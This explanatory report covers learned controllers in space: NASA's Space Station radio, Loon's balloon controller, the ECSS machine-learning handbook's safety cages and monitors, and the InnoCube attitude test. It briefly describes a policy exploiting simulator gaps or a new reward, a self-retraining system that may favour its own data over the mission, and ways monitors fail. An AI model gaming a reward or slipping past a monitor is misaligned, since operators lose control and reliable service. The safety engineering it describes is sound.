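A command took up to 40 milliseconds to reach the station, take effect and show results on the ground, so the learner could make at most 25 decisions a second. The receiver updated its count of corrupted frames only once a second, so 25 consecutive settings could all get the same error rate. The team could instead estimate errors from the signal strength, which the receiver reported 100 times a second.

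To match each result to the settings that produced it, the engineers had the system send a command, wait for the longest possible round trip and attribute the next result to that command. Labeling each frame with its settings would have failed on bad trials, because a setting bad enough to corrupt the frame would also destroy the label. The timing method relied on the command link from the ground, which was more robust than even the most robust setting of the link the learner controlled, so a bad setting could not prevent the next command from arriving.

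The neural networks ran on a PC at the ground station, as a diagram in slides by Hackett and colleagues (2017) shows. The radio on the Space Station carried out the PC's commands. After ground tests, the team tried the system in orbit for two weeks in May 2017. It typically had two usable passes a day, each lasting eight or nine minutes, according to *Cognitive Radios Will Go Where No Deep-Space Mission Has Gone Before* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020), which four team members wrote. Conditions varied with the weather, and the Space Station's solar panels reflected the signal.

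The article describes the link as stable, but gives no error rates and no comparison with the earlier table. NASA counts 20 flight experiments. If each used one pass, they lasted at most three hours in total. Even if the link had held in all 20, this would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 14 per cent of such passes fail.

### What exploring cost on the live link

At 25 a second, trying each of 920 combinations once would take 37 seconds of a pass, and trying all 30,400 simulated ones would take 20 minutes, longer than two passes. The networks' predictions made such a search unnecessary, but the networks first needed some data. At the flight system's speed, 200 exploratory transmissions would last eight seconds, just short of the ten at which an outage begins under ITU's recommendations. The networks could begin each pass with saved weights instead of starting afresh,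 and the team built the software to compare both options.

In IEEE Spectrum, NASA's Richard Reinhart and colleagues name "catastrophic forgetting" as the biggest problem of the tests. The networks lost earlier knowledge as they learned from new data, and the radio's performance degraded significantly because it had to keep retraining. In a statement published by WPI, Reinhart said the algorithm "trains in a way that does not disrupt the communications links". Both statements can be true if the link held while its settings got worse. Still, screening individual trials did not protect the controller against bad updates to its own weights.

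The learner forgot because it relied on a limited window of recent records and lost part of what it knew whenever the window moved, according to the WPI thesis *Extension on Adaptive MAC Protocol for Space Communications* (2018). The remedy was a second kind of ensemble, in which each member keeps what it learned in a different period. A basic version flew in August 2018 and forgot less often. According to IEEE Spectrum, it remained unclear how to train the part that selects a member for the current conditions and how to ensure that the chosen member has mastered those conditions.

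### Steering a balloon through uncertain winds

A Loon balloon had no engine to push it sideways, so it moved up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. The station-keeping task was to stay within 50 km of a chosen point so that people there kept their connection. The balloon ran on solar power, and changing altitude used energy that the communications equipment might need.

Suppose the upper wind blows east at 10 km/h and the lower wind blows west at the same speed. A balloon 40 km east of its target point stays in the upper wind for two hours and ends up 60 km away. If it then descends, it needs another hour to get back within the 50 km range, and customers lose service for two hours in total. If the lower wind has disappeared by then, the balloon cannot return until another westward wind develops.

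Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a balloon measures wind only at its own position and along the path it has taken, and that forecasts are not always accurate. Candido, then Loon's chief technology officer, estimates that there are about 3^960 possible decision sequences, a number with more than 450 digits. The earlier controller, StationSeeker, used simplified rules that engineers had refined over many years.

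Loon and Google trained the replacement on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, using a form of Q-learning that estimates the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average. Bellemare and colleagues describe the method in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2020). They credit data augmentation (training on altered copies of existing data) and a "self-correcting design" with overcoming the imperfect data. Training on altered winds can keep a policy from depending on one exact forecast, much as randomised training helps a robot tolerate different friction.

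Training ended before the flight, so Loon's computers then only had to run the finished network minute by minute, which takes little computation. The network's weights stayed fixed during the flight, so the kind of forgetting that affected the radio could not occur.

### Peru and the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. The company measured how far each balloon drifted from a ground device that monitors mobile service. The learned controller kept its balloon consistently closer. This was encouraging, but luck could have played a part because the test used only one balloon per controller.

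The next trial lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to perform very well. A newer version of the learned controller steered a group of balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours. Candido reports that it kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker flew quickly towards the target, often overshot and had to turn round. The learned controller tried to get close less often and drifted within the permitted area, which left more energy for larger manoeuvres.

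The trial logged nearly 3,000 flight hours in 39 days, so an average of about three balloons were flying at a time. They shared a region and its weather, so the trial contained far fewer independent tests than its flight hours suggest. It also covered only those 39 days at one location. The Pacific controller had different weights from the one over Peru, so the two results are for different policies.

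The trial compared performance and could not show that serious failures were rare. Even if none had occurred in 3,000 independent flight hours, the failure rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a flight as long as Loon's longest, which lasted 312 days (7,488 hours), would have about seven failures.

Loon then introduced the learned controller into normal operations. Candido reports improvements "on almost every axis" but gives no figures for that period, which would have covered more places and seasons than the trial did.

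### Safeguards and supervision

Loon surrounded the network with what Candido calls a "safety assurance layer" to make sure it always flew the balloon safely. Candido does not explain which limits the layer checked or what it did when the network broke one. The network could only influence the balloon's altitude.

Both balloons over Peru flew without human intervention for the whole test, though Candido and a colleague watched. Operators may still have been able to intervene, but Candido does not describe who could override the controller in normal service. StationSeeker would have made a good fallback because it had flown for years and did not use a neural network policy, but Candido does not mention an automatic switch to it.

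The experimental setting provided most of the radio's protection. The radio had the robust command link, and the extra power in Ferreira's simulations came on top of a level already sufficient for the worst expected conditions. The learner responded to a sudden drop by exploring again. Engineers could presumably have gone back to the earlier table, because they had built the learner to replace it within the same equipment, but Hackett and colleagues do not describe an automatic handover. Both projects therefore had a conventional controller that could have served as a fallback, but there is no published evidence that it took over when the learned one failed.

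### Does it help that a balloon cannot change the wind?

The balloon task may look easier than many others because the controller's actions do not alter the wind. Let w be the wind everywhere, and x the balloon's position, altitude and battery charge. The transition probabilities then split into two factors:

P(w', x' | w, x, a) = P(w' | w) × P(x' | x, w, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor, so developers can replay the same recorded winds to two controllers and compare where the balloons end up. Flying two real balloons close together also gives a reasonably fair comparison. Replaying recorded demand is less reliable for a satellite operator, because customers who got poor service may have tried again or given up, so the record partly reflects the old controller's decisions.

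But the radio has the same advantage, since its settings don't change the weather, the station's path or the reflections from the solar panels. This advantage therefore cannot explain why the balloon project got further.

In other ways the balloon's task was harder. Its actions determined where it would be hours later, how much charge it would have and which winds it could measure, while the radio's learner could ignore the future. A simulator good enough to train in, backed by a company that had flown balloons for about a million hours, probably helped Loon more. Balloons also drift slowly, so a controller that acts every minute can correct many small mistakes before they matter.

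### How the two approaches compare

| | Space Station radio | Loon balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of change | Distance, weather, reflections | Winds, available solar power |
| Response to change | Retrained during operation | Frozen policy, trained on varied conditions |
| Effect of a bad decision | Lost or corrupted data until the next command arrives | Hours out of range, possibly longer |
| Published flight evidence | 20 short experiments | Peru test, 39-day trial, normal service |
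| Automatic conventional fallback | None described | Safety layer, details unpublished |

The balloon's frozen policy was easier to test because its weights stayed the same throughout the Pacific trial, while the radio's changed with each retraining. Loon could freeze its policy because it could simulate the stratosphere well. The radio team argues for continued learning because even the best models cannot capture a real environment's complexity, and because a radio near Mars may have to wait 8 to 40 minutes for instructions from Earth.

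That argument is strongest for distant probes, where learning by trial is also most dangerous. When the Space Station radio tried a bad setting over its ground station in Cleveland, the setting lasted a fraction of a second because the next command was sure to get through. If a distant probe chose settings that cut off contact with Earth, nobody could send a correction. Before such a mission could rely on a learning controller, engineers would have to show that the probe returns to a known working setting by itself, for instance after a fixed time without contact.

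### What followed

The SCaN Testbed burned up in the atmosphere on 3 June 2019, after more than 4,200 hours of tests of all kinds, according to Space Daily's *Communications testbed leaves legacy of pioneering technology* (2019). NASA had hoped the learning project would reach level 5 on its nine-level technology readiness scale. The project's record gives a final level of 3, although it covers a whole fellowship, not just the radio. The only product the record lists as delivered to users is software for scheduling antennas that communicate with deep-space missions.

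NASA's later work has concentrated on decisions other than link settings. *Cognitive Engine One*, by Gannon, Downey and colleagues, describes a framework for spacecraft that can use several communications providers. According to NASA, a small satellite, TES-11, has tested in orbit parts of the framework that let a satellite book time with ground stations and download data without human help. This automates scheduling but does not continue the experiment in learning link settings by trial.

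Loon closed in 2021 and published its flight data. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) then turned the station-keeping task into a public benchmark for testing new controllers in simulation.

On 27 May 2025, a learned policy controlled Astrobee, a free-flying robot on board the Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, believe this was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space. They too trained the policy on varied conditions, changing the robot's target positions and the distribution of its mass in simulation, then tested it on the ground before the flight.

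## The European space handbook for machine learning

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) issued its machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, on 15 November 2024, giving European space projects a common guide. Airbus convened the group that wrote it, according to ESA's slide presentation *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*. The other members came from ESA, the French and German space agencies, ArianeGroup, Spacebel and the software company MathWorks.

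### Guidance, mostly for other kinds of learning

Like every ECSS handbook, the machine-learning handbook is not binding. ECSS asks projects to apply the existing software standards as far as they can, and to drop only the activities that have nothing to check in a learned component. Beyond that, each project has to define its own standard for artificial intelligence.

The handbook covers software in criticality categories B, C and D, but not category A, the most demanding, which includes functions that lives depend on. ECSS says the handbook focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer, such as a photograph labelled "cloud". Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, for instance to learn what normal telemetry looks like.

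A controller trained by reinforcement learning belongs to neither group. The ECSS handbook covers reinforcement learning in about a page. It defines the term, compares methods that build a model of the environment with methods that don't, and weighs simulated against real training environments. It gives no method for checking that a reward matches what the operator wants, and no criterion for when a simulator is realistic enough.

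The usual test for a supervised model, counting correct answers on held-out labelled examples, does not transfer directly to a controller. A controller's actions partly determine its next inputs, so a recording made under another controller may lack the states that the one being tested would cause. Scores on single decisions can also mislead. A controller that gets 99 per cent of its decisions right, with independent errors, has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one error in an hour if it decides once a minute. Developers can instead hold back whole simulated episodes, with weather, demand and faults not used in training, and run the policy through each one from start to finish.

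The handbook also excludes training on board a spacecraft, because ECSS considers it unlikely in the near future. The chapter on failure analysis assumes that training raises no safety questions. This is reasonable for a network trained offline, but not for a controller like the Space Station radio's, whose training trials ran over the live link. The advice on complete systems is more useful for reinforcement learning because it treats the learned component as a black box, so it applies to a policy as well as to an image classifier.

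### Why the software standards fit badly

According to Hedegaard, in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI*, the existing ECSS software standards do not easily accommodate machine learning because they are based on the assumption that a program's behaviour is visible in its code. A programmer writes an if-then rule, a reviewer reads it, and a tester runs both branches. The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated multiplications and additions, and one test executes nearly all of it without showing how the network will behave on other inputs.

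ECSS lists seven challenges, taken from a white paper by DEEL, a research project on dependable learning with members from aviation, railways and the car industry:

- **Probabilistic assessment.** Safety engineers and machine-learning developers both use probabilities but define them differently. An accuracy of 99 per cent on a test set is not a failure rate per hour.
- **Resilience.** A system should keep working after a fault, but with learned components it is harder to define abnormal behaviour or to build a redundant copy that works differently.
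- **Specifiability.** Developers often choose machine learning because nobody can write down the full requirement.
- **Data quality and representativeness.** Gaps in the data become gaps in the behaviour.
- **Explainability.** Engineers can't easily find out why a network chose an action.
- **Robustness.** Small or unfamiliar changes in the input can produce large errors.
- **Verifiability.** Many methods of checking exist, but their limits are poorly understood.

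ECSS often calls learned components "stochastic", which can be confusing because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The randomness is in training, so two runs on the same data usually produce different networks, and test results for one do not carry over to the other.

### Operating conditions and data

ECSS wants developers to check whether they need machine learning before they train anything, and to try the simplest adequate method first. If they go ahead with machine learning, they describe the conditions the system must handle, known as the operational design domain. ECSS borrowed this concept from the European aviation regulator. For a satellite's bandwidth controller, these conditions might include demand of up to 4 Gbit/s, rain fades of up to 10 dB, reports no more than five seconds old and at most one gateway out of service.

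Developers then compare the data with this domain. The data need to cover combinations of conditions as well as each separate range. Four conditions with five levels each give 625 combinations, and 10,000 samples could easily include none with heavy rain, peak demand and a lost gateway together.

Real data is scarce because the satellite has often not flown yet. Projects therefore rely on laboratory measurements and simulators, some of which run the actual flight software on an emulated processor. ECSS considers the differences between such simulators and reality generally small but hard to quantify. In reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit even a small difference if doing so earns reward, so these differences matter more there than in image labelling.

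Developers divide the data into three sets: one to train the network, one to help choose settings, and one to test the result. With fewer than 10,000 samples, a common split is 80, 10 and 10 per cent. With more than a million, a split of 98, 1 and 1 per cent can be enough. ECSS advises using the test set only once, because developers who keep adjusting a network after seeing its test score are in effect training it on the test data.

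Even a perfect score on such a test supports only a modest claim. Testing on a tenth of 10,000 samples gives 1,000 results, and if all are independent successes, the failure probability is below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Testing on one per cent of a million samples gives 10,000 results and lowers the bound to about 0.03 per cent. That may be enough for sorting photographs, but a controller that decides once a minute makes more than half a million decisions a year, so a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would mean about 160 failures a year.

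### Testing the model

ECSS recommends testing important subsets separately because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a controller succeeds in 9,950 of 10,000 test minutes, or 99.5 per cent. If demand is heavy in 100 of the 10,000 minutes and 40 of the 50 failures occur then, the controller succeeds only 60 per cent of the time under heavy demand.

Testers also feed the neural network inputs from outside the training conditions, add noise, and search for small input changes that cause large errors. This search matters for a satellite network if outsiders can influence the inputs, for example by sending false demand reports from customer terminals.

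Another method resembles code coverage for ordinary programs. In one version, a test set has full coverage if it activates every internal unit of the network at least once. This is a weak requirement because a few inputs may be enough to meet it, while a network with 1,000 units that are each on or off could have up to 2^1000 patterns of activity.

Statistical tests draw conditions at random from an assumed model of the operating environment. If failures are rare, most runs are uninformative. ECSS cites research on subset simulation, which approaches a rare failure in stages. If one run in ten gets within a certain distance of failure, one in ten of those gets closer still, and so on until the fourth stage, which is failure itself, the failure probability is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. The estimate can be no more accurate than the assumed model of the environment.

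Formal methods can cover every input in a chosen range. An algorithm calculates a region that contains all possible outputs and checks whether it lies within safe limits. To see how this works, take the tiny network

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation puts y between −1 and 2. In fact y never leaves the range 0 to 1, because the two terms rise together. With a safety limit of 1.5, the simple calculation fails to prove a network safe that is perfectly safe. Better methods give tighter bounds but need more computation, sometimes more than training did. ECSS recommends these methods with care, supplemented by sampling, because they quickly become difficult for networks of practical size.

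Radiation particles can flip bits in memory, a problem that most ground-based systems can neglect. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38. Testers can deliberately flip bits in the weights to see which errors matter, and add protection such as voting between copies.

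### Tests on the flight hardware

Spacecraft computers have little memory and power, so developers often shrink a trained network. Pruning removes connections that contribute little, and quantisation stores weights with fewer digits. If weights between −1 and 1 are limited to 256 evenly spaced values, rounding can shift each weight by up to about 0.004. Even shifts this small may reverse a choice between two actions with nearly equal scores.

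The smaller network is a new network, so ECSS recommends repeating the evaluation and tests. Some properties, including computing time, power use and memory use, show up only on the target hardware. For example, a controller that must decide every 10 milliseconds fails if the flight computer takes 15 milliseconds per decision. For categories B and C, developers should also consider whether the software that runs the network needs separate qualification.

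### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what an error in the network would do to the spacecraft, which tests of the network alone can't show. They list the ways each component could fail and determine the effect of each failure, first locally and then on the whole system. An extended version, FMECA, also ranks failures by severity and probability.

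ECSS provides a list of failure modes for learned components. Applied to an imaginary bandwidth controller, it gives a table like this:

| Failure mode | Example | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | No new allocation | Old allocation stays while demand moves |
| Function performed wrongly | Valid allocation that starves one beam | One area loses service |
| Wrong timing | Allocation arrives a minute late | Bandwidth goes where demand was |
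| Too little input | One gateway's reports are missing | Its customers appear to need nothing |
| Incorrect input value | Telemetry has frozen | Controller misses a surge |
| Value out of range | Allocations exceed total bandwidth | Transmitter rejects the command |

Engineers can fill in such a table without knowing how the network works, which is convenient but puts nearly everything peculiar to machine learning in the second row. The table lists a mistake that happens only in rare weather as the same failure mode as one that happens every evening. FMECA should separate them by probability, but nobody can calculate that probability from the network's weights, and tests only estimate it for the conditions they cover.

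### Criticality categories

The effects found in the analysis determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software. ECSS has four severity levels. Catastrophic effects include loss of life and failures that spread to other systems. Loss of the mission is critical, and the two lower levels are major and minor degradation of the mission.

The category also depends on whether there is a compensating provision, which is hardware, other software or an operating procedure that prevents the harm if the software fails. The provision must meet conditions in ECSS's dependability and safety standards.

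| Worst effect of failure | Controller alone | Controller with a qualifying provision | The provision, if it is software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Critical, such as loss of mission | B | C | B |
| Major degradation | C | D | C |
| Minor degradation | D | – | – |

Suppose a learned controller points a satellite, and a bad command could leave the satellite spinning with its solar panels in the dark until the battery dies. That failure would lose the mission, so the controller alone is category B. Engineers then add a conventional controller that takes over if the satellite turns too fast. If this backup qualifies as a compensating provision, the learned controller can be category C. The backup software must then meet the stricter category B requirements, but engineers know how to check conventional software.

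If the provision is a hardware switch or a ground procedure, no backup software needs to be category B. But a procedure only works if people have time to carry it out. It is no use for a satellite that loses power in 40 minutes but passes over a ground station every 90 minutes.

The second example is a controller that divides a payload's bandwidth. Suppose its failure halves throughput until operators reset it, and the project classes this as major degradation. The controller is then category C, unless a qualifying provision allows it to be category D. If that provision is a conventional allocation program, the program is category C. If the project instead classes the loss of throughput as minor, the controller is category D without any provision.

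The worst possible effect decides the category, even if it is rare. If the payload controller could permanently destroy the only transmitter, its failure would end the mission, so the controller would be category B. If its interference could make an aircraft crash, the effect would be catastrophic, and the controller would be category A and outside the handbook's scope. With a qualifying provision, however, it would be category B and the handbook would apply. The exclusion of category A therefore keeps learned components out of only those life-critical functions where nothing else would prevent the harm.

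*Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) proposes a way to extend assurance to category A. Independent assessors would check the data and the model for categories A and B, and category A would also need formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. The proposal comes from the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and is not a standard. Petrucci lists distribution shift, rare cases and the cost of formal verification as remaining problems.

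### How a safety cage works

The main mitigation in the ECSS handbook is the safety cage, which was also used around the learned attitude controller on the small satellite InnoCube. The handbook gives the example of a Moon lander whose network estimates its height above the surface so that the engine fires at the right time. Firing too early uses extra fuel, which the lander may be able to spare, but firing too late destroys the lander.

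Suppose the lander is falling straight down at 60 m/s and the engine can slow it by 3 m/s every second, after allowing for lunar gravity. These figures are invented, but they show how engineers could build the cage step by step:

1. **Define the catastrophic state.** The lander hits the ground at high speed.
2. **Find an invariant**, a condition under which escape is still possible. The lander's height must be at least v²/(2a), the distance it needs to stop. At 60 m/s this is 60²/(2 × 3) = 600 m.
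3. **Define a warning state** that begins before the lander violates the invariant. If the engine takes a second to respond, the lander falls another 61 m and speeds up to 61.6 m/s, from which it needs 633 m to stop. The warning must therefore start at 694 m. If the height measurement can be wrong by 20 m, it must start at 714 m.
4. **Write a rule**, which pairs a condition with a fixed response. At this speed, if the measured height is 714 m or less and the engine is off, the cage starts the engine.
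5. **Choose the type of intervention.** Starting the engine is an action, which forces a change. An inhibition prevents one, for instance by blocking a command to switch the engine off too soon.

The network can still time ignition above 714 m, where its better accuracy may save fuel. A limit of 1,500 m would make the cage safer against late firing but would leave the network little control over timing, and the lander might run out of fuel. ECSS therefore warns against cages that are too tight as well as too loose.

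### Checks on the network's answers

The cage needs its own information about the height. One option is a reference algorithm, a conventional program that also estimates the height. The cage compares the two estimates and stops relying on the network if they differ too much.

If the network is normally accurate to 5 m and the conventional program to 30 m, they can differ by 35 m when both work properly, so a lower tolerance would cause false alarms. At a tolerance of 35 m, a network error of up to 65 m can go unnoticed if the conventional program is 30 m off in the same direction. The comparison therefore limits the error in an accepted answer, though not to the network's normal 5 m.

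A distribution check tests whether the inputs resemble the training data. If they don't, the system can switch to the conventional estimate. This would help if the lander met terrain or lighting that was rare in training. But the answer can still be wrong when the inputs pass the check, because the network can make mistakes on familiar inputs, and a check that examines each input separately can miss an unfamiliar combination.

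ECSS gives another example from a planned rendezvous in orbit, where a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft from images. A Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm that combines predicted motion with measurements, calculates a range of plausible distances. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can rely on other sensors or move away. But if the filter also uses the network's estimates, a slowly growing error in them could shift the plausible range too and never trigger an alarm.

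One of the handbook's clearest recommendations is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". If two networks are each wrong in 1 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 per cent of cases. But if they learned from similar data, and the second is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 0.6 per cent, sixty times as often. The recommendation would rule out counting an ensemble of learned agents, one of the remedies suggested for the frequency-assignment controller, as a safeguard. It may be stricter than necessary for networks with different sensors and different training data, whose errors might be fairly independent, but it spares engineers from having to prove that independence.

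For category B, ECSS also recommends that the cage and the network share as little hardware as possible, including power supplies, memory and data connections.

### Dangerous handovers

ECSS warns that a handover between the network's plan and the backup's plan can take the system through unsafe states, even when both plans are safe.

Suppose beam A uses frequency slots 1 and 2, its neighbour B uses 3 and 4, and the fallback plan swaps them. If A moves first, both beams transmit in slots 3 and 4 until B moves, and if B moves first, the same conflict occurs in slots 1 and 2. The controller has to switch one beam off briefly or move it through a free slot, so the order of the steps needs testing as well as the plans.

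Handovers also carry a cost when nothing is wrong. Let p be the probability that the network makes a dangerous error during a mission phase, c the share of such errors the cage catches, f the probability of a false alarm and b the probability that the backup fails after taking over. The probability of a dangerous outcome is then

P = p(1 − c) + pcb + (1 − p)fb

With p = 0.01, c = 0.95, f = 0.05 and b = 0.02, P is about 0.0017, compared with 0.01 without the cage. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the last term, in which a false alarm switches control from a healthy network to a backup that fails. A more sensitive alarm would catch more errors but could increase the total risk. The calculation assumes that the backup's failures are independent of the network's, which engineers would have to justify.

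### Three hard cases for the cage

The lander's cage works because the stopping distance can be calculated from physics. Fuel-pipe pressure and a satellite's permitted interference also have known limits, but many goals in a communications network do not. A bandwidth allocation may be acceptable now and still fill a queue that causes an outage ten minutes later. The balloon had the same problem, since no single change of altitude was necessarily wrong, but a series of them could carry it out of reach of any useful wind. Where nobody can state the safe region, a cage can enforce the known limits and monitor for poor performance, but it can't guarantee good service.

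A monitor can also share a fault with the network. Suppose both use the same lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it reads 50 m too high. The cage starts the engine when the reading is 714 m, at a true height of 664 m. The lander is then 30 m short of the distance it needs and hits the surface at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. The network and the conventional program may agree throughout the descent. ECSS suggests adding a second or third lidar, or a camera as a different source of information. If lunar dust affects lasers, the camera is the better protection, because the lidars would all fail together.

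The third difficulty is that some systems have no safe state in which to wait. A satellite can often switch to safe mode until operators find the fault, though its customers lose service meanwhile. A lander descending to the Moon can't pause, and a person on Earth could not take over in time, because radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to travel from the Moon to Earth and back, during which the lander would fall about 160 m. The backup must be able to finish the landing by itself, and the cage must hand over control while the backup still has time to do so. ECSS says that the design has to be based on the available reaction time. The lander then needs a complete conventional system, which the network can improve on by saving fuel or landing more precisely.

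### Monitoring and updates after launch

ECSS distinguishes two reasons why a tested network can perform worse in service. In behaviour drift, the correct response to a given input changes, for example because an engine has failed. In data drift, the inputs themselves change, for example because an ageing camera produces darker images.

Operators should therefore monitor inputs, outputs and how close the system comes to the limits of its cage. They should also be able to upload new weights securely and keep older versions. ECSS generally prefers retraining on the ground, partly because a system that retrains itself may favour actions that improve its own data over actions that serve the mission.

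The handbook recommends introducing a new version gradually. In a shadow deployment, the new network runs alongside the old one, but its outputs have no effect. This works well for an image classifier but is less informative for a controller, because the new network never has to respond to the results of its own actions. In a canary deployment, the new version first handles a small share of cases, perhaps a few beams, and gets more if it performs well. A faulty update can still affect some customers, but it doesn't reach the whole network at once.

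### The planned standard and NASA's rules

ECSS is preparing a standard that could make some of the handbook's guidance contractually binding. An October 2025 chart of ECSS engineering documents lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation", as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025). As of mid-2026, it was not in *Space engineering*, ECSS's list of published standards in that field.

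ECSS revised the general software standard, which does appear on that list, on 30 April 2025. ECSS (2025) lists a security file and an annex on code verification among the main changes, but nothing on machine learning. ECSS also planned to reissue its standards on a digital platform by the end of 2026, with requirements separated from explanations and means of compliance. The machine-learning standard may first appear in that form, though this is a guess.

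ESA is funding KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space and its own technology centre to develop a verification plan and software tools for machine learning. The partners hope the project will help extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard. Their three test cases are detecting anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. All three involve interpreting data rather than choosing actions as a controller would, so the project may not fill the gap in reinforcement learning.

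In the United States, NASA (2022) set its software engineering requirements in NPR 7150.2D, where only statements with the word "shall" and a requirement number are mandatory. NASA's software engineering handbook has two topics on artificial intelligence, one for engineering and one for assurance, but a handbook topic is not a numbered requirement. None of the requirement titles from SWE-209 to SWE-223 mentions machine learning, though a relevant clause could appear elsewhere. Two of these requirements concern code coverage and the number of paths through safety-critical code. A neural network could do well on both measures after very little testing, because its code has few branches and its behaviour depends on its weights.

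## A learned attitude controller in orbit: the InnoCube test

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned a satellite in orbit to a chosen orientation, inside a safety cage of the kind ECSS describes. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and is about the size of a loaf of bread. The University of Würzburg developed it with the Technical University of Berlin, and it went into orbit on 14 January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained the network entirely in simulation and then uploaded it to the satellite, as they describe in *LeLaR*. The name is short for the German for "learning attitude control".

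### Turning a satellite with wheels

A satellite's attitude is its orientation in space. InnoCube changes its attitude with three reaction wheels, which are small flywheels at right angles to each other. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns the other way, because total angular momentum stays constant:

I_sat × ω_sat = −I_wheel × Ω_wheel

I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change a body's rotation. ω_sat and Ω_wheel are the changes in the rotation speeds of the satellite and the wheel. Based on InnoCube's published figures, speeding up a wheel from rest to 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) turns the satellite end over end at about 8 degrees per second, or around its long axis at about 35 degrees per second. The controller has to brake the wheel at the right moment to stop the satellite at the target.

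InnoCube is also slightly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field constantly twists it. The wheels can resist this, but they have to keep gaining speed. Magnetorquers, electric coils that push against the Earth's field, are far weaker than the wheels, but they can cancel the satellite's magnetism or help slow the wheels.

The satellite already had a conventional proportional-derivative (PD) controller. In simplified form, its rule is

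torque = −k_p × (attitude error) − k_d × (turning rate)

The first term pushes the satellite towards the target and the second brakes it. Engineers choose the constants k_p and k_d. LeLaR replaces this one-line rule with a network that has three hidden layers of 64 units each.

### Inputs, commands and reward

Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the turning rates, the wheel speeds, the magnetic field and the last command. It receives most of these measurements for both the present and the previous second, which shows how the satellite is responding. The network outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales into torques for the three wheels. The calculation takes 38 milliseconds on a processor with 256 kB of memory.

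The reward in training depends mainly on the attitude error. It is highest when the satellite is within about 1 degree of the target, and increases there as the satellite turns more slowly. Further away, the policy receives a moderate reward whenever the error shrinks. If the error is growing, the policy receives a small penalty when the growth is slowing and a larger one otherwise. The reward also falls as the turning rate and the remaining error increase. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 14 seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

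Djebko and colleagues trained the network with a version of the policy-gradient algorithm PPO and varied the simulator's parameters. They changed the satellite's inertia by up to 15 per cent on each axis, although their estimate from flight data differed from the design value by no more than 2.5 per cent. They measured sensor errors on a duplicate of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and increased these errors by 20 per cent in the simulator. They also varied the orbit and how accurately the magnetorquers cancelled the satellite's magnetism.

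### New limits and more training

The original network controlled both the wheels and the magnetorquers. It used the magnetorquers to keep wheel speeds above 350 rpm, because speed measurement and control are unreliable below that. This process takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but at first the team could run tests only during ground contacts, which lasted at most 12 minutes. They therefore flew only the part of the network that controls the wheels.

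After uploading the controller but before first testing it, the project also tightened the operating limits. The table shows how far the new limits were from the training conditions.

| Limit | Original training | First flight | December flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed, by axis | 16,400 rpm | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 rpm | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm |
| Change in wheel speed per second | 336 rpm | 50 rpm | 100 rpm |
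| Satellite's turning rate | No limit | 20 degrees per second | 20 degrees per second |

On 30 October the team flew the original network anyway, with software that capped its commands at the limit. The satellite started about 149 degrees from its target and settled after 114 seconds. However, the network had not been trained to keep the turning rate low, and on a long turn the satellite might have exceeded 20 degrees per second and triggered a shutdown.

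The team therefore trained the network further on the ground, in a simulator that included the new limits. They added a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, well below the shutdown limit. They also penalised abrupt changes in command, to stop the network from exploiting the new reward by switching the wheels back and forth. This stage took a billion simulated steps, or about 32 years of flight at one step per second.

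The December network had different weights from the October one, so the October flight can't count towards its test record. The retraining also shows that a safety decision that seems to concern only operations can make a learned controller out of date. With the PD controller, engineers could have used a short formula to check the effect of lowering the limit.

### What the simulator missed

The satellite's behaviour differed from the simulation in four main ways:

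- **Unresponsive wheels.** Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes ignored commands for several seconds and then jumped. On 8 December this happened twice in one turn, which took 132 seconds to settle.
- **Late starts.** After power-on, each wheel waited for a random time of up to about 20 seconds before it responded. One wheel could start at once while the other two stood still.
- **False readings.** On 15 December the measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 rpm. The satellite's attitude did not change, so the jump was a measurement error.
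- **Weaker magnetic compensation.** The plan was to use two sets of magnetorquers, but this needed two control computers running at once, and the project dropped it for safety reasons.

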